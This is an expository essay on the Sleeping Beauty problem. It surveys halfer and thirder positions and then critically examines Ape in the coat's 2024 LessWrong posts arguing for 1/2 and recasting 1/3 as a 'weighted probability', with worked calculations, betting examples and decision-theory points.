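# Is the Sleeping Beauty dispute merely verbal? Ape in the coat's answer

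## The problem, and the claim that both answers are right (2000 to 2017)

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability. Beauty, the subject of an experiment, wakes without knowing what day it is, and must decide how confident to be that a certain coin landed heads. Philosophers call a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, a credence. Thirders say Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, and halfers say 1/2. Winkler estimates in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, a survey for mathematicians, that about a hundred articles had been written on the question by 2017. It is still open. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts thirders as the majority among published positions, but also responds to a new halfer defence from 2025.

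Some writers think the two camps do not really disagree, because each correctly answers its own question or uses "credence" in its own sense. In *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ape in the coat (2024) partly agrees. The author argues that the camps had a substantive dispute about which mathematical model fits the experiment, and that the correct model gives 1/2. The author considers the remaining disagreement semantic, because 1/3 is the correct value of a different quantity, "weighted probability".

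### The experiment and Elga's argument

On Sunday the researchers explain the procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, question her, and let her sleep until Wednesday. If it lands tails, they wake and question her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget this, and wake and question her again on Tuesday. The two wakings feel exactly alike. Each time, they ask her what her credence is that the coin landed heads.

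The puzzle reached philosophers through Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Game theorists already had a version of it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published one in 1997, gave reasons for two different answers, and suspended judgment between them. Elga did not. When Beauty wakes, she knows that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
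- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

The coin lands heads only in H1, so her credence in H1 is her credence in heads. T1 and T2 are part of the same course of events and differ only in which day it is for Beauty. A belief about one's place in a course of events, such as "today is Monday", is a self-locating belief.

Elga first supposes that Beauty is told the coin landed tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2, but nothing in her experience would favour either, and the same facts about the world would hold in both. Even a very modest principle of indifference then requires P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), where the bar means "given that", so P(T1) = P(T2).

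To compare H1 with T1, Elga changes the time of the toss. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it on Monday night instead, and the timing should make no difference to her credence. Now suppose someone tells her that it is Monday. She is in H1 or T1, and her credence in H1 is her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which ought to be 1/2. So P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

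Elga admits that this result is strange. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible course of events, and the drug has not yet affected her memory. Elga explains that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. She gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her overall credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Elga counts the case as a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, by which someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow, and expects no new information or mental mishap in between, should adopt that credence today.

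### Lewis and the double halfers

In his 2001 reply, David Lewis agreed that T1 and T2 are equally probable but denied that H1 and T1 are. He argued that only new relevant evidence can change a credence, and that Beauty gets none by waking, since she knew all along that she would wake. So P(H1) stays at 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each.

The awkward part comes when Beauty hears that it is Monday. This removes T2, and rescaling what is left gives

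P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Beauty is now more confident of heads than of tails, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Lewis accepted this. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom 2007) quotes Lewis as saying that Beauty has gained evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it". Bostrom finds this hard to reconcile with the premise. If news about her place in time can be evidence about the coin, then finding herself awake inside the experiment is also news of that kind, and Lewis gave no reason for counting one and ignoring the other.

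Ackermans turns much the same complaint into a proof. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no evidence about the toss, so her credence in heads is 1/2, divided between heads-and-Monday and heads-and-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday. If she updates on this in the way Lewis has her update on learning that it is Monday, her credence in heads must drop below 1/2, and it drops to exactly 1/3 if the four combinations of toss and day were equally likely in the dream. A Lewisian can still reply that a Beauty who reasons in her dreams is in a different experiment, but Ackermans considers and rejects this reply.

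Double halfers avoid the 2/3 by keeping their credence in heads at 1/2 both on waking and on learning that it is Monday. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, gives a rule with this effect. Beauty first spreads her credence over possible worlds, that is, complete ways for things to go, and revises that distribution only when the set of worlds open to her changes. She then divides each world's credence among the moments in it that might be the present one. Waking eliminates no world, so heads and tails keep 1/2 each. Learning that it is Monday rules out one moment in the tails world but not the world itself, so tails keeps its 1/2, all of which now goes to the Monday moment.

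| | Heads, on waking | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday | Heads, on learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Double halfers, in the bottom row, agree with Elga about the untossed coin and with Lewis about waking. Ape in the coat is one of them. Their position requires giving up the usual way of updating, which would turn 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 into 2/3, and they defend this departure in different ways. In Winkler's list, one says that conditioning is the wrong rule here, another says that there are two kinds of "it is Monday" event, and a third denies that Beauty should be uncertain of the day at all.

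Weatherson describes the deadlock as a clash between static and dynamic considerations. The answer 1/3 seems right if we consider only the moment of waking, with its three open possibilities, while 1/2 seems right if we consider the passage from Sunday to Monday, in which nothing surprises Beauty. Making the numbers more extreme does not settle the dispute. Bostrom has the researchers wake Beauty on a million further days after tails. A thirder must then give heads a probability of 1/1,000,002, and Bostrom finds such confidence that a fair coin landed tails excessive. Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, has them wake her every day for a year after tails, which makes the thirder's answer 1/366, and thinks the example makes 1/2 much harder to defend.

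### Two questions in one

Groisman concluded that both camps are right. The proposal relies on some standard terms, which a die can illustrate. One roll is a trial. The sample space is the set of possible outcomes, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, of which exactly one occurs. An event is a set of outcomes, and it corresponds to a statement that is true or false of the trial. For example, "the number is even" is the event {2, 4, 6}, with probability 1/2. In Beauty's case, a trial is one complete run of the experiment, from Sunday to Wednesday, and {heads, tails} can serve as a sample space. "Beauty wakes on Tuesday" is then the event {tails}. "Today is Monday" is harder to treat as an event, because in a tails run it is true at one waking and false at the other.

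Groisman removes Beauty altogether. A machine tosses a fair coin, puts one green ball in a box if it lands heads and two red balls if it lands tails, and repeats this many times. On any given toss, the probability that the machine puts a green ball in is the probability of heads, 1/2. But in the long run N tosses yield about N/2 green balls and N red ones, so a ball that the machine later picks out at random is green with probability (N/2) / (3N/2) = 1/3. "A green ball is put in" and "a green ball is picked out" are different events, because they belong to different experimental setups, and anyone who treats them as one event will think that 1/2 and 1/3 contradict each other. (Groisman also calls 1/3 the average number of green balls per toss. That is a slip: the average number is 1/2, and 1/3 is the green share of the total.)

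In Sleeping Beauty, wakings take the place of the balls. The probability that the coin landed heads is 1/2 under the setup of coin tossing, and the probability that this awakening is a heads-awakening is 1/3 under the setup of waking. Groisman allows that the question to Beauty can be read either way, but says that the researchers ask it under the setup of waking, so her answer should be 1/3. This reconciliation therefore favours the thirders somewhat.

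They also depend on the box holding balls from many tosses. After a single toss the box holds one green ball or two red ones, and a ball picked from it is green with probability 1/2. After two tosses the probability is 5/12, and it approaches 1/3 only as the number of tosses grows. Beauty goes through the experiment once, and Elga meant 1/3 to hold for that single run. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) also considers the one-toss version, and objects that it leaves out the erasure of Beauty's memory. Ape in the coat rejected the strategy in the post *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*.

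The idea reached a wider public in 2016 through the puzzle columnist Pradeep Mutalik. Quanta Magazine's *Solution* to that January's puzzle explains the split by saying that halfers count experiments while thirders count awakenings. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) gives a simple example of the same contrast. If Beauty always guesses heads, she is right in about a third of her awakenings and in half of the experiments.

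Scoring rules give the same two numbers. Suppose Beauty states a credence x in heads, and her score is the logarithm of the credence she gave to the side that came up. If she is scored once per experiment, her expected score is ½ log x + ½ log(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. If she is scored at each awakening, the tails term counts twice because she wakes twice on tails, and her expected total is ½ log x + log(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/3.

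Mutalik argues that nothing deeper divides the camps, because they agree once the stakes are fixed. In the column's puzzle, Beauty takes one bean from a bag at each waking and eats all she has taken at the end. If the coin landed heads, bag H holds seven jellybeans and bag T seven poisoned pills. If it landed tails, H holds one jellybean and six pills, and T holds six jellybeans and one pill. Her probability of surviving is 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/7)² = 25/49 if she chooses H and 1/2 × (6/7)² = 18/49 if she chooses T. She should choose H, as anyone reasoning with a credence of 1/2 would. In a variant, the researchers repeat the experiment for months and offer the bags only at her hundredth waking. Her survival now depends on a single bean, and about a third of wakings follow heads, so T is the better choice, with a survival probability of roughly 4/7 against 3/7 for H. Readers from both camps chose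 correctly in both versions.

Beauty can work out the best plan for the whole experiment whatever her credences are, as Winkler remarks, so agreement on the plan does not settle which credence is right. The same column also traces the dispute to what counts as valid information for Beauty to update on, which does not sound like a difference of definition.

In March 2016 Mutalik moved the ambiguity into the words "landed heads". Suppose the researchers mount the coin on a plaque, just as it fell, and lock it in a safe in Beauty's room. The answer is 1/2 if the question is about the act of tossing, and 1/3 if it is about the side the coin is showing now. Winkler doubts that most mathematicians would accept this, since the two events are equivalent and equivalent events have equal probabilities. The objection is strong, because if Beauty gives 1/2 to "the coin landed heads" and 1/3 to "the coin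 is showing heads", she must give at least 1/6 to "it landed heads and is not showing heads", which she knows to be false. So if there is an ambiguity, it is better to look for it in "credence" than in the description of the coin.

Winkler calls people who accept either answer, depending on interpretation or phrasing, "dualists". He also reports a separate group of "objectors", who think no answer is correct because the problem cannot be well posed. Frank Arntzenius was an objector before he became a thirder.

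### A test for merely verbal disputes

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to check such diagnoses. The standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about. In general, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and partly verbal when a disagreement about the facts also contributes.

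Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes that does not require people to say what they mean by a word, which they are often bad at. The parties stop using the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and not just verbally. This new disagreement must be part of the original one, meaning that settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to settle the original question too. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. For example, two people who disagree about whether someone is a "murderer" may still disagree, without using that word, about whether the accused used the knife. But it is hard to find anything the two sides in the dispute about Pluto still disagree on once they stop using the word "planet".

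When a dispute is over what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the banned word with two new ones, one for each side's definition. For Beauty these might be "credence₁", which matches the share of experiments, and "credence₂", which matches the share of awakenings. Halfers and thirders would then have to find a claim about one of these credences that one camp accepts and the other denies.

Chalmers allows one exception, for disagreements that a language has no other words to express. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to express deep moral differences, but those differences would not be verbal. Chalmers expects such cases to be rare in English and to involve only especially basic concepts. If halfers and thirders can't express a disagreement without the word "credence", that is evidence of a verbal dispute only if "credence" does not express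 such a basic concept.

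## The case that only one half is a probability (early 2024)

Ape in the coat thinks the dispute between halfers and thirders would survive Chalmers's test, because they also disagree about how to model Beauty's current awakening.

*Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, posted in February 2024, uses Groisman's ball machine to illustrate this disagreement. The machine's 1/3 depends on a random draw from the full box. Beauty's experiment has no such draw, because a single coin toss fixes which awakenings occur. Suppose the machine instead tosses once and then draws one ball. Halfers would accept this, but thirders would want two draws after tails, since Beauty wakes twice, and the old argument about counting per experiment or per awakening would start again. The author suggests that both camps could accept the original machine because it has two random steps, and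 each camp took a different one to represent Beauty's situation. Thirders treat "this awakening" as a random pick from three possible awakenings, while halfers treat it as a random pick from two states, one for each side of the coin.

Ape in the coat insists that at least one camp must be wrong, because "probability" has an exact mathematical definition and it should be possible to check whether a number fits it. By contrast, "sound" in the old puzzle about a tree falling where nobody can hear it is a loose everyday category, and people can draw its boundary where they like.

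Some commenters were unconvinced. One replied that probability theory gives 1/2 on one sampling assumption and 1/3 on another, and that "there isn't necessarily any sampling assumption that's objectively correct here". The same thread includes a defence of the view that when several wakings all happen, one is picked out only in the observer's mind, and she may choose her assumption by asking whether she cares about being right at each waking or once per toss. Another commenter pointed out that probability theory has no procedure for turning an English description into a sample space. The author conceded this, but answered that a bad translation can be recognized by the paradoxes it produces. To defeat the "two valid answers" view, then, the author has to show that the thirder's model breaks a mathematical rule, not just that it rests on a choice.

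### Two wakings, one outcome

The attempt came in March, in *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*. The outcomes in a sample space must be mutually exclusive. Elga's three situations (H1, T1 and T2) fail this condition if a trial is a full run of the experiment, because after tails Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. The gap in time doesn't make the two wakings exclusive, just as getting five dollars the day after a coin lands heads doesn't make the payment and the heads exclusive.

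The author's sample space therefore has two members. One is heads with a Monday waking, and the other is tails with a Monday waking and a Tuesday waking. "Monday" now names the event that a Monday waking happens at some point in the run, and "Tuesday" likewise, which gives

P(Monday) = 1, P(Tuesday) = 1/2, P(heads | Monday) = 1/2, P(heads | Tuesday) = 0.

Beauty wakes at least once in every run, so "awake" also has probability 1, and P(heads | awake) = 1/2. Her probability for heads stays at 1/2 when she wakes and when she learns that a Monday waking has happened. The author reaches these double-halfer answers with the ordinary rule for updating.

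Both of Elga's equalities hold in this model. H1 has probability 1/2, and so do T1 and T2, which are two names for the same outcome. Elga's argument fails only at its last step, which requires the three probabilities to add up to 1.

*Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem* had already covered several rival models, which the author thinks fit other experiments. Lewis's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would be correct if the researchers woke Beauty only once after tails, on a day chosen at random. News that it was Monday would then raise the probability of heads to 2/3. The answer 1/3 would be correct for an observer who visits the laboratory on one randomly chosen day and finds Beauty awake. For the observer, the four combinations of coin and day start at 1/4 each, and seeing Beauty awake rules out heads-and-Tuesday. The observer learns something because Beauty might have been asleep,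 but Beauty could never have observed that she was asleep. The author also thinks the drug doesn't put her in the observer's position, because she still remembers the rules and knows that T2 always follows T1.

In the comments the author adds a short proof. Suppose that A₂ happens always and only after A₁, and that the two are exclusive and make up the whole sample space, so their probabilities add up to 1. If P(A₁) = 0, then A₂ happens without A₁ before it. If P(A₁) > 0, then P(A₂) < 1, and in some trials A₁ happens without A₂ after it. Both results contradict the first assumption. A thirder can accept this proof, since it shows only that two things that happen in the same trial are not exclusive outcomes of that trial, and not that Beauty must treat each whole run as one trial. One commenter agreed that the author's treatment was possible, but objected that "you haven't shown that they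 definitely can't be treated differently".

Philosophers usually treat them differently, using centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them. T1 and T2 are then the same world with different times marked, and only one of those times can be now. The author quotes Silvia Milano, who grants in the paper *Bayesian Beauty* that both wakings happen, but holds that they exclude each other from the point in time at which Beauty considers the problem. The author traces this practice to a 1979 paper by David Lewis and complains that Lewis offered no mathematics for it, only the question "Why not?". The complaint is fair, but a missing argument does not prove an inconsistency. As a commenter remarked, Elga's model does not violate the axioms of probability. The author replies that it satisfies them only as a model of some other experiment, in which just one of the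 three wakings takes place.

A drawback of the author's own model is that it gives "today is Monday" no probability, because the statement does not pick out a set of runs. (Meacham's double halfer, by contrast, gives 1/4 to "tails and Monday".) One commenter found the missing probability hard to accept, because when Beauty wonders aloud what day it is, her question has an answer, and an experimenter who overhears her knows it. The author replied that after tails there are two such moments with different answers, so there is no single answer for her.

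Another commenter proposed revealing the missing credence by placing an ice-cream stand on each side of the laboratory, one open only on Monday and the other only on Tuesday, and seeing which way Beauty walks. The author could handle this case too, since a Monday waking happens in every run and a Tuesday waking in half of them, which makes the odds 2 to 1 for the Monday stand. A thirder who gives "today is Monday" a credence of 2/3 has the same odds, so the author lets Beauty act as a thirder would while denying that she can have a credence about which day it is.

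Commenters also asked about copies. Suppose that after heads Beauty wakes in Room 1, while after tails the researchers split her into two people, who wake at the same time in Rooms 1 and 2. Both rooms are occupied after tails, so by the earlier reasoning "I am in Room 1" and "I am in Room 2" should not be exclusive either. Yet the author treats them as exclusive and recommends Lewis's numbers here, including 2/3 for heads on learning that one is in Room 1. The author's reason is that the copies are different people with no causal link between them, whereas Beauty on Monday becomes Beauty on Tuesday and will feel the effects of a large Monday meal. That difference may matter, but it comes from a view about personal identity, since the definition of a sample space doesn't specify who counts as the same person.

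### The simulation test

The author also has a statistical argument. A computer simulates the experiment many times and records the coin and the day at every waking. Each rival model then generates a similar list, and the test is whether someone could tell it from the real one. Lewis's model fails because tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday each make up a quarter of its list but a third of the real one. Elga's model gets the proportions right, as does a model that draws one of the four combinations of coin and day at random and discards heads-and-Tuesday. But both produce their entries in random order, while in the real list a tails-and-Tuesday entry always comes straight after a tails-and-Monday entry. The author's model tosses a coin and writes one entry for heads or two for tails, so it gets both the proportions and the order right.

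One commenter had taken the other models to be probability distributions, with a program that drew one sample at a time, and could not see why the author's model was allowed to produce two entries at once. The author's program draws a whole run and then lists its wakings. The author says it essentially repeats the program for the experiment, so it could hardly fail to match the experiment. Another commenter asked why heads should make up a third of the list if its probability is a half. The author explained that the list records awakenings, not outcomes. If someone records the results of a fair coin but enters every tails twice, two-thirds of the entries will be tails even though the coin is fair.

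That explanation works, but it also weakens the test. If the halfer's 1/2 need not match the share of heads in the list because it is not about entries, a thirder can say that 1/3 is about a single entry and not the sequence. A model of what Beauty should believe at one waking does not have to reproduce the order of many wakings. Someone who loses track of the date in a place where rainy days come in pairs can still have a sensible credence that it is raining today, and no one would test that credence by using it to generate a year of weather, one independent day at a time. A thirder can also write a program that generates the list in the right order and then marks one entry at random as "now". The list passes the test, and in a long list the marked entry is heads about a third of the time.

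The author would object to the marking because nothing in the experiment picks an entry at random. But that was already in dispute before the simulation began. The test does refute the view that successive wakings are independent of each other, but a thirder need not hold that view.

*Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, the first post of the series, simulates 100,000 runs and gets the familiar result that heads accounts for half of runs and a third of awakenings. It then simulates a coin that lands heads only a third of the time, and the share of heads among awakenings falls to 0.196, or about 1/5. So anyone who thinks the coin has a 1/3 chance of heads, and also counts by awakenings, should answer 1/5. The thirder must include the extra tails awakening only once, either in the coin's probability or in the counting.

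### The same bets from different credences

*Beauty and the Bets*, from late March 2024, applies this to gambling. It shows that halfers and thirders can each keep their own probability whether bets pay at each awakening or once per experiment, although people often say that Beauty should act on 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Suppose Beauty stakes 1 on heads, losing it if the coin landed tails and winning x if it landed heads. The bet breaks even when her expected gain is zero.

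| | Thirder | Halfer | Break-even x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bet at each awakening | ⅓x − ⅓ − ⅓ = 0 | ½x − ½ × 2 = 0 | 2 |
| One bet per experiment | ⅓x − ⅓a − ⅓b = 0, with a + b = 1 | ½x − ½ = 0 | 1 |

With a bet at each awakening, the halfer counts a loss of 2 on tails, because Beauty will lose her stake twice. With one bet per experiment, the thirder has to split a single loss into two parts, a and b, one for each tails awakening. Only their sum enters the calculation, so the split doesn't matter. Halfers who follow Lewis's model get some of these odds wrong, which the author thinks is how "thirder odds" got their name.

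The result weakens a well-known argument for 1/3. Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) defended that answer with a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered at different times that each look fair to the bettor but together guarantee a loss. For example, Beauty might be offered a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads, then at every waking a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who considers each bet separately finds them all fair, but she loses 5 either way, with −15 + 10 on heads and 15 − 20 on tails. A halfer who counts as in the table sees that the waking bet loses 20 on tails, and refuses it. *Sleeping Beauty as a Mind Killer*, a later post that takes up the author's solution, gives a reason to count this way. Beauty can predict what she will do on the other betting day, because an exact counterpart of her is making the same decision.

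If both camps make the same bets, the bets cannot show which camp has the right probability. Betting decisions depend on the product of probability and utility (how much an outcome is worth to the bettor), and the factor of 2 for tails can go into either one. Armstrong, in a report on decision theory for problems of this kind, likewise holds that a few principles settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified. In the March post, Ape in the coat still wants a tie-breaker and argues that thirders put the factor in the wrong place.

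Suppose that on Sunday Beauty bets 1 on heads at even odds, with payment on Wednesday. When a thirder wakes, her credence in heads is 1/3, so the bet seems to be worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and she should be willing to pay a small fee to cancel it. She would then pay in every run to escape a fair bet. (The observer who visits on a random day and finds Beauty awake should pay, because the observer has learned something.) The thirder can avoid this mistake by counting only half of the loss at each tails waking, which makes the bet worth 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. Ape in the coat objects that waking up would then change the utility of a bet she has already made, and that the utility would have to change back on Wednesday. The halfer's probabilities and utilities stay the same throughout.

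A commenter who leaned towards 1/3 thought this description did not fit thirders. The commenter answered that thirders can value each awakening equally from Sunday onwards, and would regret a bet only if nobody had made the payouts clear beforehand. In this commenter's view, the halfer had to keep adjusting for the number of awakenings. Another commenter suggested that a thirder who knows only her Monday answer will count can use her credence in heads given Monday, which is 1/2, and leave her utilities unchanged. The author rejected this because Beauty has not observed that it is Monday, but agreed that she could get the right odds by giving the Tuesday bet no value.

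The charge that the thirder's utilities shift amounts to a complaint that her method is untidy. She wants the same money throughout and accepts the same bets, and only the share of a single payment that she assigns to one waking changes. Ape in the coat calls her method "unnecessarily complicated" and appeals to Occam's razor, which is a reason to prefer the halfer's method but does not show that the thirder has made an error.

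### The room that changes colour

A second tie-breaker is meant to show that thirders miss a profit. In Technicolor Sleeping Beauty, which the author takes from Rachael Briggs, the room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. Beauty may bet on tails, risking 3 to win 2, but the bet counts only once per experiment, even if she accepts it at both tails wakings.

If she always bets, she loses 3 in half of the runs and wins 2 in the other half, for an average of ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5. If she instead decides on Sunday to bet only in a red room, she always wins 2 after tails, because she is certain to see red on one of the two days. After heads she wakes only once, and half the time the room is blue and she doesn't bet. Her average gain is ½ × 2 − ½ × ½ × 3 = 0.25. Betting only in a blue room works equally well.

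The author's model leads naturally to this plan. A red waking occurs in half of the heads runs and in all of the tails runs, so

P(heads | red) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

Thirders, the author says, already give heads 1/3 and regard the colour as irrelevant, so they have no reason within their model to think that red rooms offer a better bet. The commenter who leaned towards 1/3 replied that thirders can adapt to this payout and follow the same strategy. The commenter is right, because thirders can derive the strategy from their own probabilities. A thirder in a red room who plans to bet only on red expects ⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × 2 = +1/3. If she plans to bet in both colours, each tails waking carries only half of the prize, and she expects ⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × 1 = −1/3. Multiplying by the average number of bets she accepts in a run, 3/4 under the first plan and 3/2 under the second, gives 0.25 and −0.5,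 the same as the halfer's figures. The author allowed that thirders could probably get there with prompting, but maintained that nothing in their model suggests it.

The colour helps because it lets Beauty coordinate her bets across two wakings even though she can't communicate between them. A coin of her own would also help, but less. Suppose she tosses it a few times at each waking and bets only if she gets a pattern she chose in advance, which has probability p. The pattern turns up with probability p in a heads run and at least once with probability 2p − p² in a tails run. The probability of heads, given that the pattern turns up at least once, is therefore 1/(3 − p), which is close to 1/3 for a rare pattern and exactly 1/2 for one that is certain to appear. At the same stakes, her average gain is p/2 − p², which is at most 0.0625.

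These cases create a difficulty for the author's own side. Every sequence of tosses is rare, and every room is red or blue. By the same calculation, P(heads | blue) is also 1/3, so Beauty should apparently move to 1/3 whatever she sees. Briggs had used this against halfers, because the colour seems to give no information about the coin. The author answers that P(heads | red or blue) is still 1/2, and that Beauty's plan determines which event she observes. If she has settled on red, she observes "red" when she wakes in a red room, but only "red or blue" when she wakes in a blue one, because her plan did not single out blue.

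Another commenter, a halfer, objected that this tells Beauty to ignore part of her evidence. She may not care about blue, but she can see that the walls are blue, whatever she decided on Sunday. The author denied that she ignores anything, saying that "blue" is not among the events in her model until she prepares herself to look for it. This is a strange reply, since she can see the blue wall either way. If the colour does count as evidence, Beauty ends up at 1/3 in every run and could have predicted this on Sunday, which is the author's own objection to thirders. The commenter wanted a different rule for halfers that would leave Beauty at 1/2 in either room.

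## One third as a weighted probability (the post of May 2024)

If 1/3 is not Beauty's probability of heads, it is odd that so many careful people arrive at it and that it gives them the right bets. A commenter on *Beauty and the Bets* explained this by saying that "probability" generalizes in more than one way once there are several copies of an agent, so the two camps should use different words and stop arguing. The author replied that the series had already shown that only one of the two quantities is a probability, and that the next post would define the other. That post appeared on 8 May 2024.

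### Balls instead of awakenings

In the main example in Ape in the coat's post, an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads the player gets a blue ball, and on tails she gets a blue ball and then a red one. The example involves no sleep or amnesia.

A run has two possible outcomes, "heads and a blue ball" and "tails and both balls", each with probability 1/2. The player gets a blue ball in every run and a red ball in half of them, so P(blue) = 1 and P(red) = 1/2. Since she always gets at least one ball, she learns nothing about the coin from receiving one, and P(heads | blue or red) = 1/2.

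The author expects some readers to feel that this leaves something out, because getting a ball seems to happen once on heads and twice on tails. In probability theory, though, an event either happens in a run or doesn't, so it can't happen twice. To count the balls separately, the author defines an "indexical sample space", which is like an ordinary sample space except that several of its members may occur in the same run. (Indexicals are words like "today" and "this", which refer to different things depending on when and where someone uses them.) The members here are heads-and-blue, tails-and-blue and tails-and-red.

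Each member occurs in half of all runs, so their ordinary probabilities add up to 3/2. Dividing by 3/2 brings the total back to 1 and gives each member 1/3. The result is the weighted probability P′:

P′(heads) = (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3, P′(blue) = 1 / (3/2) = 2/3, P′(red) = (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3.

The divisor, 3/2, is the average number of balls per run. In Sleeping Beauty it is the average number of awakenings. If the researchers wake Beauty once on heads and N times on tails, the same calculation gives

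P′(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × N) = 1/(N + 1),

while P(heads) stays at 1/2 whatever N is. This yields 1/3 for the standard experiment, and also the 1/366 and 1/1,000,002 that halfers used to embarrass thirders. Read as a weighted probability, 1/1,000,002 expresses no confidence about the coin. It is the long-run share of awakenings that follow heads, which nobody disputes.

If P′ were an ordinary probability, it would describe a different game, in which the experimenter hands out only one ball per run. The ball would be blue two times out of three, and the coin would show tails every time the ball was red and half the times it was blue.

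### Why the number changes

According to the post, P and P′ are both 1/2 on Sunday, because nothing can yet happen twice. P stays at 1/2 throughout, while P′ drops to 1/3 when Beauty wakes and returns to 1/2 on Wednesday.

An ordinary credence should obey conservation of expected evidence, which says that a person's probability today must equal the value she expects it to have, on average, after she learns more. She therefore cannot be certain in advance that it will fall. P′ violates this principle, since Beauty knows on Sunday that it will fall to 1/3 the next day. The author therefore proposes a separate principle for P′, "Conservation of Expected Evidence and Weight", under which P′ may change because Beauty gets new evidence or because the number of members of the indexical sample space that can occur in one run changes.

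The two kinds of change can cancel out. Suppose a witness who is right two times out of three looks at the coin and tells Beauty, at every waking, that it landed heads. Her ordinary probability for heads rises to 2/3. Tails has probability 1/3 but counts twice, so P′(heads) is 1/2, the same as on Sunday.

It is less clear why the weight should change overnight. Beauty knows on Sunday how many awakenings each side of the coin will bring, and could calculate then that a third of awakenings follow heads. The post also applies P′ to a bet on an ordinary fair coin, where the bettor has to repeat the bet if the coin lands tails. P′(heads) is 1/3 there too, although nobody goes to sleep. The thing being counted changes between Sunday and Monday, from Sundays, which come once in every run, to awakenings, which come once or twice. A value of P′ therefore means little unless we know what is being counted.

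The author also says that amnesia is irrelevant to whether P′ applies. The ball example supports this, but it also shows that P′ need not be anyone's credence. A player who remembers what she has received should have credence 1/2 in heads when she gets the first ball and 0 when she gets the second, never 1/3. If she were blindfolded and made to forget the first ball, she could not tell which ball she was holding, and a thirder would average over the two possibilities and arrive at 1/3, as Elga did with Monday and Tuesday.

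Ape in the coat says that thirders use ordinary probabilities in most problems but switch to weighted ones, without noticing, in problems such as those with memory loss, and blames "our flawed intuitions" for the switch. The example of the blindfolded player suggests a better reason, because the thirder's number changes exactly when the player loses track of which ball she has. A thirder can accept that P′ can be defined without amnesia and still say that amnesia is what makes it relevant to belief.

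### From P to P′ and back

To use P′ for betting, the author pairs it with a "weighted utility", defined as

U′(X) = P(X) × U(X) / P′(X).

Suppose that at each waking Beauty stakes 1 on heads and stands to win 4. On tails she loses her stake twice, so a halfer expects ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 per run. The weighted utility of heads is (½ × 4) / (1/3) = 6, and that of tails is (½ × −2) / (2/3) = −3/2. The weighted calculation therefore also gives ⅓ × 6 − ⅔ × 3/2 = 1. The two calculations always agree because U′ is defined so that P′ × U′ = P × U.

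The author believes this dissolves the remaining dispute over whether the extra awakening belongs in the probability or in the utility. He writes that P(heads | awake) = 1/2 and P′(heads | awake) = 1/3 "mean exactly the same thing", since each implies the other. He thinks that if people had known about weighted probability before Lewis introduced centred worlds, they would have given both numbers and seen nothing to argue about.

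The equation P × U = P′ × U′ can't support this conclusion by itself, because it holds for almost any numbers. Suppose someone insists that a fair coin has a 9/10 chance of landing heads. For a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, the formula gives heads a utility of (½ × 1) / (9/10) = 5/9, and tails a utility of (½ × −1) / (1/10) = −5. The bet is then worth 9/10 × 5/9 − 1/10 × 5 = 0, as it is for everyone else. With utilities adjusted like this, the person would accept and refuse the same bets as people who know that the coin is fair, even though their disagreement about the coin is plainly not verbal.

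The trick is well known in decision theory. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, gives the same formula and shows that it works for any rival probability function that assigns nonzero probability to every state to which the original does. The adjusted utilities are "state-dependent", meaning that the value of the same prize can depend on how the world turns out.

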